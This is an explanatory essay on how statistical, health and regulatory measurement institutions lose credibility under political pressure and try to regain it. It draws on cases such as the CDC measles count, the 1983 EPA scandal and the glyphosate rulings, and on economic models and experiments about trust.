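# How measurement institutions lose and regain credibility after politicization

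## What measurement institutions do and how politics can discredit them

On August 25, 2026, Pennsylvania's health department reported two measles-linked deaths to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which keeps the national measles tally. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, then asked the CDC's director to remove them from the tally, according to three unnamed sources in Abutaleb and Levine's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Kennedy asked to remove Pennsylvania measles death from CDC tally, sources say* (2026). The CDC left both deaths out of its next update.

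Readers of the CDC's website could not tell who was right because they had no access to the patients' records. Most people are in the same position when a government publishes an inflation rate, a regulator calls a pesticide safe, a standards body approves a cipher, or a testing center reports that an AI model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. A *measurement institution* is a body whose main product is a technical finding (a statistic, test result, standard or risk assessment) that others use but cannot redo. National statistical offices are the clearest examples. Health agencies and regulators also do other work, but they act as measurement institutions when they count, test or assess.

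Few users can check a figure themselves, so they rely on the reputation of whoever produced it. *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2025), a handbook from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, gives this as the reason a statistical agency's value depends on its credibility as well as its accuracy. *Credibility* here means how much an audience changes its beliefs when the institution reports something, and *trustworthiness* means whether the findings deserve belief. An institution can have one without the other, since the public may believe a dishonest office for years or ignore an honest one.

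*Politicization* is pressure from those in power, or a credible appearance of it, to make findings depend on who would welcome them. Staff may refuse every request and publish the figure they would have published anyway, but outsiders who saw the pressure cannot see the refusal. *Capture* occurs when the pressure succeeds and the institution reports what a government, an agency or an industry wants, regardless of the evidence.

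The British philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture on auditing, that getting trust back is the wrong aim, because trust is valuable to those who give it only when they place it well. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much when they handed him their savings. Parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine trusted too little, and exposed their own and other people's children to measles. She later said more bluntly that "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life" in a talk titled *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*

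If O'Neill is right, a poll in which more people say they trust an agency is poor evidence that the agency has recovered, because polls record attitudes, and those can be mistaken. Trustworthiness is much harder to establish, partly because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness. O'Neill also observed that governments had spent twenty or thirty years adding targets, audits and reporting duties to make institutions more trustworthy, yet most polls showed that trust had fallen. Part of her explanation was that outsiders could not use the paperwork. A reform may improve an institution's conduct without giving the public a way to judge it, so any remedy for politicization has to make the findings more reliable and enable people outside the institution to tell that they are.

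### How pressure enters

Accounts of political manipulation usually feature a minister who orders statisticians to print a false number. Aragão and Linsi (2022), in *Many shades of wrong*, looked closely at three scandals over economic statistics, in Argentina, Brazil and Greece, and found that this seldom happened. Officials more often supplied a convenient guess where nobody knew the true figure, picked a convenient method from among the legitimate ones, or rearranged the underlying transactions so that a correctly calculated figure came out better. All three governments had been caught, so the study cannot show how common each tactic is in general. It does show how much a government can do without an outright lie. The main channels are these:

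- Appointments and dismissals. President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025, hours after the bureau published disappointing job numbers, and called the numbers "RIGGED", as Zapler recounted in *Trump escalates war on federal data* (2026). On paper the post was among the best protected in the US statistical system: the National Academies' 2021 edition of *Principles and Practices* had cited its fixed term and Senate confirmation as an example of how to shield an agency's head.
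- Budgets. The US Census Bureau went into its preparations for the 2030 census short of experts after the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce, according to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*. Cuts like these need not aim at any particular finding. The more targeted danger, in the National Academies' view, is an agency that lives entirely on what its parent department allots, since the department then has leverage that nobody outside can see.
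- Choice of method. In 2007 new managers at Argentina's statistics office changed the health insurance plan in the consumer price index to one whose price varied less. There is often a lot of room for such choices. Aragão and Linsi cite a calculation in which the value of foreign investors' stakes in unlisted Danish companies came to anything from 22% to 156% of Denmark's GDP, depending on which internationally accepted method the statistician used.
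- Timing and suppression. Venezuela's government stopped publishing inflation figures as its economic crisis deepened, an example that the economist Justin Wolfers gives in *The Sentence That Used to Protect American Statistics* (2026). Fixed release calendars are the usual defense, because anyone can notice a missed date.
- Wording. When the CDC left out the Pennsylvania deaths, it attached a note to its table: the available information did not establish whether measles had caused them or whether the patients had died of something else while infected. A note can be accurate word for word and still change what a reader concludes. For this reason the National Academies want statistical agencies to write their own press releases, and would let a department's political staff review a draft only to make sure that it contains no policy pronouncements.

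Pressure through one channel can also make the others unnecessary. A statistician may soften the next report without being asked after seeing a colleague lose a job over an *unwelcome finding*, meaning one that hurts people with power over the institution that publishes it. Because nobody ordered the change, an investigator who later looks for an improper order will not find one.

### Bad faith, bad work and false accusations

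Measurement also goes wrong for ordinary reasons, such as when a survey loses respondents, a laboratory uses the wrong sample, or an office cannot fill its posts. These *competence failures* suggest a lack of skill, staff or money, whereas an *integrity failure* suggests bad faith. The distinction is standard in research on broken trust. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) used it in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* to compare apologies with denials. Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi apply it to organizations and conclude from earlier studies that integrity failures destroy more trust than competence failures and that apologies do less to repair the damage. Kurt Dirks, one of Kim's co-authors, offered a reason in WashU's *Removing the shadow of suspicion*: once people blame someone's integrity, they give the original act more weight than any later repentance.

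The two kinds of failure call for different treatment. StatsChat (2025), a New Zealand blog about statistics in the news, mentions ordinary reviews of Britain's Office for National Statistics and New Zealand's 2018 census, in which independent experts examine the procedures to get the best feasible numbers. Such a review is a sensible response to a failure of competence but a much weaker response to a charge of bad faith, because people who suspect the institution will want to know who picked the reviewers.

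In practice, incompetence and political interference can be hard to separate, especially when budgets are involved. When a government leaves an agency with too few staff, the agency becomes less competent for a political reason. It then makes mistakes or revises its figures heavily, and its critics can present the mistakes as proof of rigging.

A charge of rigging may also be false, so it is important to know what real interference looks like. Aragão and Linsi follow Kenneth Prewitt, a former director of the US Census Bureau, in defining it as an attempt to gain a partisan or regional advantage by shaping a statistic against the judgment of a nonpartisan agency. Outsiders can sometimes check a charge against this definition by establishing who stood to gain and whether anyone overrode the experts.

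In the measles case, a Pennsylvania official said that CDC staff had already accepted the state's description of the deaths when Kennedy stepped in. The federal health department told De La Garza (2026), in *RFK Jr orders measles deaths pulled from CDC count*, that the decision to remove the deaths "was made by CDC", but it did not deny that Kennedy had asked for it. The department also argued that dying of measles is different from dying with it, and a spokesperson said that county and state officials had given conflicting reports. The evidence still points towards interference, though much of it comes from anonymous sources. The case is hard to settle because a neutral agency could also have raised the same legitimate question about causes of death.

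Kennedy, for his part, publicly questioned whether someone on the staff of Pennsylvania's governor had invented the deaths. In September a coroner confirmed that measles had killed one of the two patients, a six-week-old infant, as Vohnoutka reported in *Coroner Confirms Measles Killed Pennsylvania Infant As Federal Count Still Lags* (2026). The suggestion of fabrication was therefore false for at least that death. By mid-November the state had reported eight deaths, and the federal count was still behind, according to News From The States' *As Pennsylvania’s measles-associated death toll rises, the CDC’s count lags. Why?* (2026).

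A false accusation of interference lowers an institution's credibility without making it less trustworthy, whereas actual interference, if kept secret, reduces only its trustworthiness. In their handbook, the National Academies advise agencies to avoid even the appearance of manipulation, but an agency can't control what its accusers say. They also attribute part of the decline in trust in US government data to public figures who disparaged particular agencies or releases. Someone who wants to get rid of an unwelcome finding can therefore either change it or persuade people that it has already been manipulated.

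### A worked example: the suspect evaluator

A small calculation shows how suspicion makes an evaluator's verdict less informative. Suppose a product, such as a pesticide or an AI model, has a 20% chance of being dangerous. An honest evaluator correctly classifies 95% of dangerous products and 95% of safe ones. A captured evaluator calls every product safe. The audience sees only the verdict.

Of 1,000 such products, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. The honest evaluator passes 760 of the safe ones and 10 of the dangerous ones. An audience that considers capture impossible can therefore put the chance that a product rated "safe" is dangerous at 10/770, or 1.3%. The captured evaluator passes all 1,000 products. An audience that thinks the evaluator is as likely to be captured as honest must weight the two records equally. Together they contain 1,770 "safe" verdicts, 210 of them for dangerous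 products, so this audience must put the chance of danger at 210/1,770, or 11.9%.

Suspicion makes the audience see the remaining risk as about nine times as large, even if the evaluator was honest throughout and the suspicion started with a false accusation.

For any prior suspicion of capture *c*, written as a number between 0 and 1, the chance of danger after a "safe" verdict is

(0.2*c* + 0.01(1 − *c*)) / (*c* + 0.77(1 − *c*)).

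The numerator covers the dangerous products that get through, and the denominator covers all "safe" verdicts. Some values:

| Suspicion of capture before the verdict | Chance of danger after "safe" | Suspicion of capture after "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 12.6% |
| 50% | 11.9% | 56.5% |
| 90% | 18.5% | 92.1% |
| 100% | 20.0% | 100% |

In the bottom row the verdict has no value at all. The audience ends at 20%, where it began.

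The right-hand column matters more for an institution that hopes to recover. Of the 1,770 "safe" verdicts, 1,000 come from the captured evaluator, so a listener who started with a 50% probability of capture should raise it to 1,000/1,770, or 56.5%, after one "safe" verdict. The probability rises to 79% after five in a row on unrelated products and 93% after ten, even though an honest evaluator would produce a run of five more than a quarter of the time.

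A "dangerous" verdict, by contrast, shows that the evaluator is honest, because a captured evaluator never issues one. The honest evaluator issues 230 per 1,000 products, of which 190 are correct and 40 are false alarms. The audience can therefore put the chance of danger at 190/230, or 83%, just as if nobody had doubted the evaluator. A suspect institution can still warn people, but it loses most of its ability to reassure them. Governments that pressure their own evaluators ought to worry about this, because they usually want reassurance.

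Reassuring findings cannot rebuild trust by themselves, and being proved right helps only a little. If the product later proves safe beyond doubt, suspicion drops from 56.5% to 51.3%, which is still above the initial 50% because a captured evaluator is also right about safe products. If the product proves dangerous, suspicion jumps to 95%. The audience needs to know how the evaluator reached its verdict, or what it does when the news is bad. That information has to come from an *outside check*, meaning any way for people beyond the institution's control to test a finding, such as open data, replication, a rival measure, or an audit.

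The example leaves out some things that would change the results. Real reports contain methods and data as well as a verdict, and a specialist can often judge the methods and data directly. Real audiences also start with different beliefs. A listener who starts at 10% and one who starts at 90% remain far apart after hearing the same "safe", much like two political camps listening to one agency. Pressure can also favor the opposite verdict. A government that wants a pretext for banning a foreign company's product would welcome "dangerous", and a verdict of "safe" would then clear the evaluator of suspicion that it had given in to pressure.

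The most serious omission is a captured body that sometimes publishes bad news for show. If a captured evaluator calls one product in ten dangerous, chosen at random, a "dangerous" verdict lowers suspicion of capture only from 50% to 30%. The chance that the product really is dangerous is then 64%, down from 83% without these random warnings. If the captured evaluator issues warnings at the honest rate of 23%, its verdicts are no evidence either way about capture. A captured body would presumably choose its warnings more carefully and aim them at small companies or minor hazards, much as a biased adviser may tell the truth about small things in order to mislead about a large one. An audience therefore has to ask how much each unwelcome finding hurt the people with power over the institution, because a warning that did them no harm is weak evidence of independence.

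## Models and experiments on losing and repairing trust

An evaluator that knows it is under suspicion can choose its verdicts with its reputation in mind. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s with models in which an adviser has private information and a decision maker must act on the advice before checking it. The decision maker does not know whether the adviser shares their interests. A biased adviser can give the same advice as an honest one, so the decision maker can judge the adviser only by comparing the advice with what later happens.

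### Building a reputation in order to spend it

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modeled an adviser who might be a friend, with the decision maker's own goals, or an enemy, with the opposite goals. A friend tells the truth. An enemy can gain by lying in any round, but the decision maker will then see how matters turned out and stop listening. If today's decision is minor and a major one is coming, the enemy does better to tell the truth today and lie when the major decision arrives.

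A decision maker who understands this will discount the good record, though not completely. If enemies always told the truth about small matters, their true reports would be no help in telling them from friends. Suppose instead that enemies tell the truth about 80% of small matters, and that the decision maker initially sees a 50% chance that the adviser is a friend. That estimate rises to 56% after one true report, 75% after five and 90% after ten. At 90%, a decision maker who has reasoned correctly still runs a one-in-ten risk of betrayal on the decision that matters most. For the same reason, years of accurate routine figures are weaker evidence about an election-year figure than the length of the record suggests.

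In Sobel's model the adviser knows the truth, so a single false report exposes an enemy. Real experts also make honest mistakes, which Bénabou and Laroque added to the model in *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* (1992). They applied it to company insiders and market gurus. Because even an honest guru is sometimes wrong, investors cannot tell a lie from an error, and a dishonest guru can move prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

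An invented example shows how slowly the public can detect dishonesty. Suppose an honest forecaster is right 75% of the time, and a dishonest one, who occasionally lies, is right 60% of the time. If the public starts with a 50% suspicion that a forecaster is dishonest, one wrong forecast raises it only to 62%, and one right forecast lowers it to 44%. If the forecaster is dishonest, the public needs about 54 forecasts on average to become 95% sure of it, which takes four and a half years at one forecast a month.

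Bénabou and Laroque concluded that where truthfulness is hard to verify, regulators may have to restrict insiders' trading to reduce the motive to lie, instead of relying on reputation to punish lies. Their model also implies that budget cuts can make manipulation harder to detect. If an agency loses staff and makes more honest errors, deliberate changes to its figures are easier to pass off as mistakes.

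### When honest evaluators shade their findings

Both models assumed that the honest adviser tells the truth. Morris (2001) dropped that assumption in *Political Correctness*. His opening example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think she is more likely to be racist and will discount her advice on other questions. In the model she cares only about good policy, now and later, so she may recommend a policy she thinks is mistaken to protect her influence on those other questions.

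The same thing can happen to an evaluator whom people suspect of playing down danger. Suppose half of all products are dangerous and the evaluator's tests are right 75% of the time, an accuracy Morris uses in his illustrations. The audience thinks the evaluator is equally likely to be honest or captured, and a captured evaluator always says "safe".

An honest evaluator that simply reports its evidence loses credibility when it says "safe", even if it is correct, as in the earlier example of the suspect evaluator. The audience puts the chance that the evaluator is honest at 43% after a "safe" verdict that turns out to be right, and at 20% after one that turns out to be wrong.

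Suppose the honest evaluator's tests suggest a product is safe. It could falsely report danger, which would mislead the audience today but make them fully believe its next verdict. Morris measures the harm from a mistaken belief by the square of its distance from the truth, and by that measure the false alarm is worthwhile once the next decision matters about 12 times as much as this one. The honest evaluator would never do this if the two products were equally important, but it might if today's product were trivial and next year's could kill people.

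Shading makes more shading attractive. The right-hand column below shows the results when the honest evaluator raises a false alarm about half of the products that look safe, while the captured evaluator still says "safe" every time.

| | Honest evaluator reports its evidence | Honest evaluator shades half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger after "dangerous" | 75% | 58% |
| Chance of danger after "safe" | 42% | 45% |
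| Chance that the evaluator is honest after "safe" | 33% | 20% |
| How much more the next decision must matter for a false alarm to pay | 12 times | 3 times |

The audience has learned to discount "dangerous", so one more false alarm does less harm, while saying "safe" now raises more suspicion that the evaluator is captured. The captured evaluator therefore gains little by saying "safe" and has a reason to start raising alarms too. Morris proved that if the later decision matters enough, the verdicts carry no information in any stable pattern of behavior. The audience then learns nothing about the product or the evaluator, because the evaluator wants to prove its honesty.

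If an audience judges evaluators' independence by whether they report unwelcome findings, honest evaluators will report danger more often, and some of those reports will be false.

Morris noted several limits to this result. The complete loss of information is guaranteed only when the present decision matters little compared with the later one, which is also when the loss does the least damage. Suspicion can make a biased adviser behave better and helps the decision maker learn who is biased, so its overall effect may be good or bad. Complete breakdown is less likely if honest advisers value telling the truth for its own sake, even when nobody believes them. Most importantly, the argument depends on information that the adviser cannot prove, such as an expert's overall judgment. If the adviser can show afterwards what it saw, concern for its reputation gives it a reason to tell the truth.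 An evaluator that can publish its test results therefore has much less reason to slant its verdict than one that can offer only an opinion.

### Why one bad act can outweigh many good ones

These models assume audiences that calculate perfectly, whereas psychologists have studied how real people respond. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) compared how good and bad events affected college students' trust and found that bad events had a much stronger effect. *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* (2013), a later article on the debate, quotes the resulting "asymmetry principle" that trust is "much easier to destroy than to create." Slovic saw disputes over risk as a side effect of participatory democracy, not of public ignorance, and thought they were made worse by social and technological changes that systematically destroy trust.

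Even an unbiased public could show this asymmetry, which other psychologists called a negativity bias. Suppose that an honest official falsifies one figure in 100, a dishonest official falsifies 30 in 100, and the public initially thinks there is a 10% chance that an official is dishonest. One exposed falsification raises that probability to 77%, while one honest figure lowers it only to 7%. After the exposure, the official needs about ten honest figures in a row to bring it back to 10%.

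Kim and colleagues drew on earlier research to make a similar point about integrity. People assume that a dishonest person will often behave honestly, when it benefits them or when someone is watching, but that an honest person won't cheat. They reason the opposite way about competence, assuming that an incompetent person could not have produced excellent work but that a skilled person can have a bad day. If so, the asymmetry should be strong after someone acts in bad faith, and weak or even reversed after they do poor work.

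The effect of news on trust also seems to depend on who hears it. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys on news about hazard managers, including those in the nuclear power industry. The surveys gave evidence that people's responses depended on both whether the news was good or bad and how much they already trusted the industry. An agency with a politically divided audience should therefore not expect a scandal or a reform to change everyone's trust by the same amount.

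### Apologies, denials and promises

An institution accused of wrongdoing has to respond, often before anyone knows the facts. Kim and colleagues tested two responses, apology and denial, on 200 business and management students, who played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. In a filmed interview, the recruiter mentioned a report that the candidate had understated a client's capital gains in her last job. Some students heard that she had not known the tax rules, others that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologized and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

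In a pilot with 71 other students, an unproven charge of deliberate misfiling cut ratings of the candidate's integrity from 5.1 to 2.1 on a seven-point scale. In the main experiment, denying that charge led to an integrity rating of 4.4, compared with 2.7 after an apology. When the charge was ignorance, an apology worked better, with a rating of 5.3 compared with 4.3 after a denial. Neither response seems to have fully restored trust, and the choice between them made no reliable difference to how competent the candidate seemed.

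A second experiment, with 444 students, added an official ruling that the candidate was guilty or innocent. The table gives the students' willingness to hire her, again out of seven.

| Accusation and outcome | After apology | After denial |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, no ruling | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Intent, no ruling | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Ignorance, found guilty | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Intent, found guilty | 4.1 | 2.8 |
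| Ignorance, found innocent | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Intent, found innocent | 4.4 | 5.7 |

When candidates were proven guilty, denial worked out worse than confession for both kinds of accusation. But when the offense was deliberate, students rated the integrity of the candidate who had lied about the same as that of the candidate who had confessed (2.7 and 2.6). Kim and colleagues worried that such a small penalty for lying would tempt guilty people to lie.

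The hiring scores allow a rough estimate of when denial makes sense. A guilty candidate accused of bad faith gains 0.9 points by denying it if the truth never comes out and loses about 1.25 if it does, so denial is the better bet when the chance of exposure is below about 40%. The estimate combines two experiments with different participants, so the exact figure is unreliable. But it suggests that auditors, archives and open data can change how a guilty institution first responds, because they make later proof more likely. An institution innocent of bad faith should deny the charge. Students who learned that an innocent candidate had apologized for a deliberate offense rated her integrity at 3.4, compared with 5.3 if she had denied it.

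Kim and colleagues measured trust once, right after the interview, while Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, tracked it over seven rounds of a game. In each round, participants received $6 and could keep it or pass it to an anonymous partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, did not know that the researchers had scripted the partner, who returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each later round. Half of the participants also received a false written promise of $12 before each of the first two rounds. Before round three, the partner sent a promise to return $9 every time, an apology, both, or neither.

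The lies worked in round two, when deceived participants were 35 percentage points more likely to pass the money than those who had received no message, even though the partner had just kept everything. Once the partner behaved well, participants who had not been lied to gradually went back to passing. Among participants who got no message before round three, those who had been deceived were 36 points less likely to pass by round six than those who had not. Schweitzer and colleagues concluded that trust damaged by deception never fully recovers, but they based this on extending a curve fitted to a handful of rounds. The estimated lasting loss is 37 points, with a standard error of 17, so a large lasting effect is likely but its size is very uncertain.

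Among people who had not been deceived, a promise raised the chance of passing by 58 percentage points in round three. By round six the effect had fallen to 7 points and was no longer statistically significant, because the partner's conduct had by then given them the same reason to trust. Among people who had been deceived, the promise raised the chance by only about 7 points even in round three. The apology had no detectable effect in either group.

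The last result differs from that of Kim and colleagues, who found that apologies could help. Their candidate's apology included a promise not to do it again, which may explain much of its effect, whereas Schweitzer and colleagues deliberately separated the apology from the promise. The apology in the game was also vague, since the partner expressed regret for taking too much money but never mentioned the lies.

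### From students to institutions

These experiments measured what young people thought of a stranger over an hour or two. An agency deals for decades with many audiences that already have opinions about it. Kim and colleagues expected their findings to hold in longer relationships but had not tested this. They also left for later research the responses that only organizations can make, such as dismissing staff, changing the rules or setting up an oversight committee.

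In the money game, participants learned what the partner would have returned even in rounds when they kept their money, so everyone saw the good behavior. Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledged that this favors recovery. But people who have stopped trusting an agency may also stop reading its reports, and then they would not see even years of good conduct.

In *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*, Gillespie and Dietz (2009) departed from research on pairs of people and argued that each part of an organization's system affects how trustworthy it seems. These parts include management, strategy, culture, internal controls, outside regulation and public reputation, according to Reuters Events. On this view, a sincere apology from a director is not enough if the procedures that allowed the failure are still in place. An organization's new director can also apologize for what a predecessor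 did, a situation that neither experiment covered. However, Gillespie and Dietz's framework concerns employees' trust, and employees can see much more of an organization than the public can.

Field evidence is thinner and comes mostly from companies. Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey's *Organizational reintegration and trust repair after an integrity violation* examines how a British utility tried to win back its stakeholders after a scandal over fraud and manipulated data. It weighs the merits of open investigations, accurate explanations, apologies, penance and systemic reforms. The company appears to be Severn Trent, which Reuters Events cites as proof that trust can return after deception. An earlier report by Dietz and Gillespie, announced by the University of Queensland (2012), covered failures at Siemens, Mattel, Toyota and BAE Systems, among others. Case studies can show what a company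 did before its reputation improved, but not whether it would have recovered anyway. Users of an inflation rate also can't test it themselves the way a carmaker's customers can test its next car by driving it.

The broad results seem most likely to carry over to measurement institutions: deception does more lasting harm to trust than bad conduct alone, promises do little to repair trust after lies, and a false denial damages trust when later proof exposes it. The specific numbers probably do not carry over.

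Measurement institutions may also find it harder than companies to regain trust, because they cannot honestly change their findings to please people. Brockner and Bianchi (2012), in *Breaking the vicious cycle of low trust in decision-making authorities*, argue that people tend to respond reasonably well to an authority they distrust only when it gives them both a favorable outcome and a fair process. A company can offer refunds or lower prices, but a statistical office cannot offer a lower inflation rate, and a safety evaluator cannot pass a dangerous product to satisfy its critics. An honest institution can offer people who distrust it and dislike its findings only a fair process, which is less likely to work on its own.

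## Separating science from policy: the EPA in 1983 and the glyphosate dispute since 2015

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits pollution and decides which pesticides companies may sell. It bases these decisions on its own estimates of how chemicals affect people, which few outsiders can check. The agency lost much of its credibility between 1981 and 1983. Its next administrator tried to regain it mainly by making the process more open.

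### The scandal of 1981 to 1983

Anne Gorsuch (later Anne Burford), a lawyer and state legislator from Colorado, became President Reagan's first EPA administrator in 1981. In the twenty-two months before she resigned, she cut the agency's budget, deregulated and eased enforcement, according to the short history in *American Constitutionalism*. An elected government may choose such policies. The agency's reputation collapsed because people suspected officials of doing favors for particular companies and politicians, and because the administration then refused to open the files.

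The files concerned Superfund, the program for cleaning up toxic waste sites. House subcommittees subpoenaed them, and Gorsuch withheld some on Reagan's orders. In December 1982 the House voted 259 to 105 to hold her in contempt, according to *Gorsuch Contempt of Congress Citation* by LCV, an environmental campaign group. The administration declined to prosecute her and asked a court to rule that she had acted lawfully.

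Because the administration was withholding documents, the worst explanations for the EPA's conduct seemed plausible. One allegation was that Gorsuch had held back more than $6 million for a cleanup near Los Angeles to avoid helping a Democrat's Senate campaign. Reagan fired Rita Lavelle, the head of Superfund, in February 1983, and a jury later convicted her of lying to Congress. Benjamin's *Mutually Assured Corruption* recounts that on March 9 the administration handed over the documents and Gorsuch, by then Anne Burford, resigned.

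Most of the scandal was about money and enforcement, but political pressure had also affected the agency's science. A laboratory funded by chemical companies had found that formaldehyde, used in glues and insulation, caused nasal cancer in rats, and EPA staff wanted to give the chemical a priority review. Agency leaders held closed meetings with industry scientists. In February 1982 John Todhunter, who ran the toxic substances office, decided that the evidence did not justify one. He presented this as a scientific judgment, although it departed from the agency's usual assumptions about cancer.

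In another case, headquarters let Dow Chemical comment on a draft report about dioxin, a highly toxic contaminant. Regional staff then removed a passage that named Dow's plant in Midland, Michigan, as the main source of local contamination. Nothing in the finished report showed that a passage had been removed. The public learned of these episodes from congressional hearings and leaks.

### Ruckelshaus and the "fishbowl"

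Reagan replaced Burford with William Ruckelshaus, who had organized the EPA in 1970 and led it until 1973. Later in 1973, as deputy attorney general, Ruckelshaus gave up his job rather than fire the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, which was strong evidence of his independence. The Senate confirmed him 97 to 0, according to the EPA Journal (1983), but the vote reflected his own reputation, since he had not yet changed anything at the agency.

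Ruckelshaus replaced most of the political leadership. He put John Moore, a toxicologist from the government's chemical testing program, in charge of pesticides and toxic substances, and Bernard Goldstein, a physician, in charge of research. On May 19, the day after his swearing-in, he sent all employees *Fishbowl Memo* (Ruckelshaus, 1983), which covered their contacts with outsiders and repeated his promise to the Senate that the EPA would operate "in a fishbowl".

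The memo let staff keep talking to companies and campaigners but required them to leave a record. According to the EPA's account of the rules, staff had to put every written comment from outside into the public file on a proposed regulation. If someone supplied significant new facts likely to affect the decision, staff had to add a written summary of them to the file. Ruckelshaus also published his full schedule and held regular lunches with reporters, as he recalled in *Pruitt is turning his back on transparency at the EPA* (Bangor Daily News, 2017). Rules like these would have made the formaldehyde meetings much easier to discover.

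Ruckelshaus also tried to explain risk estimates to the people exposed to the risks. A copper smelter in Tacoma, Washington, released arsenic, which causes lung cancer. The EPA estimated that the emissions might cause about four cases a year nearby, and that the best available equipment would reduce this to about one. A stricter limit might have closed the plant, which employed more than 500 people. In 1983 agency staff held public workshops to explain the estimates and their uncertainties and to ask residents for their views. Critics accused Ruckelshaus of making the town choose between jobs and lives. The owner announced in 1984 that it would close the smelter, largely because of low copper prices, so the agency never found out whether residents would have accepted its decision.

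The evidence that trust returned is thin. The Society of Environmental Journalists says the fishbowl pledge was key to restoring public confidence but gives no measurements, and Ruckelshaus was not a neutral judge of his own success. There is better evidence that the agency became more trustworthy. In 1984 it reversed Todhunter's decision and gave formaldehyde priority review, which industry did not welcome.

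Congress remained wary of the EPA. When it rewrote the hazardous waste law in 1984, it scheduled bans on burying certain wastes that would take effect automatically if the agency missed its deadlines for writing rules.

The openness rules also depended on whoever ran the agency. Ruckelshaus wrote his 2017 article because he thought Scott Pruitt, then the administrator, was abandoning them. Later administrators have issued their own fishbowl memos, most recently Zeldin (2026), in *Message to EPA Employees from Administrator Zeldin*. An administrator gives up almost nothing by signing such a memo, so the public can infer little from the signature about how the agency will behave.

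### The Red Book and its critics

In March 1983, the month Burford resigned, the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, known as the Red Book after its cover. Congress had asked for the study before the scandal peaked, partly because industry groups wanted to move risk assessment out of the regulatory agencies and into a central scientific body.

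The Red Book divides risk assessment into four steps:

1. Hazard identification: can the substance cause the harm at all?
2. Dose-response assessment: how does the chance of harm change with the dose?
3. Exposure assessment: how much do people actually take in?
4. Risk characterization: given those answers, how much harm should one expect, and how uncertain is the estimate?

*Risk management* is the separate decision about what to do, in which officials may weigh costs, jobs, law and public values. The committee advised agencies to keep assessment and management conceptually distinct, so that a wish to avoid regulation would not change the estimate of danger. It rejected the proposal for a separate institution and instead recommended that agencies publish a written assessment before deciding, have independent scientists review it, and write general guidelines in advance for handling gaps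 in the evidence.

Those gaps can matter more than the data. Suppose a daily dose of 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight causes tumors in an extra 10% of rats, and 10 million people take in 0.01 milligrams per kilogram a day. Nobody can run an experiment large enough to measure the effect of such a small dose. If the risk is proportional to the dose, the expected number of human cancers is 100. If it is proportional to the square of the dose, the expected number is 0.01. If there is a safe threshold above the human dose, it is zero. All three answers are consistent with the rat experiment, so an assessor who wants a particular result can get it by choosing among these assumptions, without changing the data.

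Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, based her objection on this kind of choice in a 1987 article on contested boundaries and in *The Fifth Branch* (1990). She argued that there is no natural line between science and policy. Regulators, companies and advisers negotiate the line, and they compete to label a disputed question "science" or "policy" because the label determines who gets to answer it. Calling Todhunter's formaldehyde decision science, for example, presented a choice about how much proof to demand as if it were a finding. Jasanoff also concluded that scientific advice works better when advisers and agencies can negotiate the boundary than when they try to keep strictly apart.

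Defenders of the Red Book can accept much of this. The committee listed about 50 points at which an assessor must choose between plausible assumptions, and it acknowledged that policy influences the choice. It proposed making those choices for all chemicals before anyone knew whom a particular result would hurt. A negotiated line between science and policy can still be useful in this way, just as a fixed release calendar is useful even though its dates are arbitrary. A 2009 National Research Council report kept the distinction but recommended involving decision makers more in planning assessments, so that the results would address the questions they faced. The same issue arises in proposals to separate the testing of AI models from decisions about releasing them.

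### Why the glyphosate verdicts differed

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup, a weed killer that the US company Monsanto introduced in 1974 and the German company Bayer acquired in 2018. American farms used about 280 million pounds of it a year between 2012 and 2018, according to the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard.

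| Body | Question | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC, 2015 | Can glyphosate or products containing it cause cancer at some dose? | Publicly available studies | Probably carcinogenic |
| EFSA, 2015 | Is glyphosate itself a cancer hazard, and what intake is safe? | Company and published studies | Hazard unlikely |
| UN pesticide residue experts, 2016 | Do residues in food pose a cancer risk? | Company and published studies | Risk unlikely |
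| European Chemicals Agency, 2017 and 2022 | Is glyphosate itself a cancer hazard? | Company and published studies | No cancer classification |
| EPA, 2017 | Is glyphosate a carcinogen, and is there a risk at real exposures? | Company and published studies | Not likely to be carcinogenic |

Regulators often explain the disagreement by the difference between *hazard*, the ability to cause harm at some dose, and *risk*, the chance of harm at the doses people receive, as EPA does in *Glyphosate*, a web page updated in August 2026. A 2025 rat study by Italy's Ramazzini Institute illustrates the distinction. Cancers appeared mostly at a daily dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram, according to *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer*, a blog post by the epidemiologist Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz (Health Nerd, 2026). A 75-kilogram adult would have to eat 125 kilograms of oats a day to reach that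 dose, even if all the oats carried the US legal maximum residue of 30 milligrams per kilogram. The rat result could therefore establish a hazard without implying much risk from eating oats. This reasoning applies less to farmworkers who spray the product, and EHN's *New study links common weed killer glyphosate to several cancers* reports that some tumors also developed at doses within regulatory limits.

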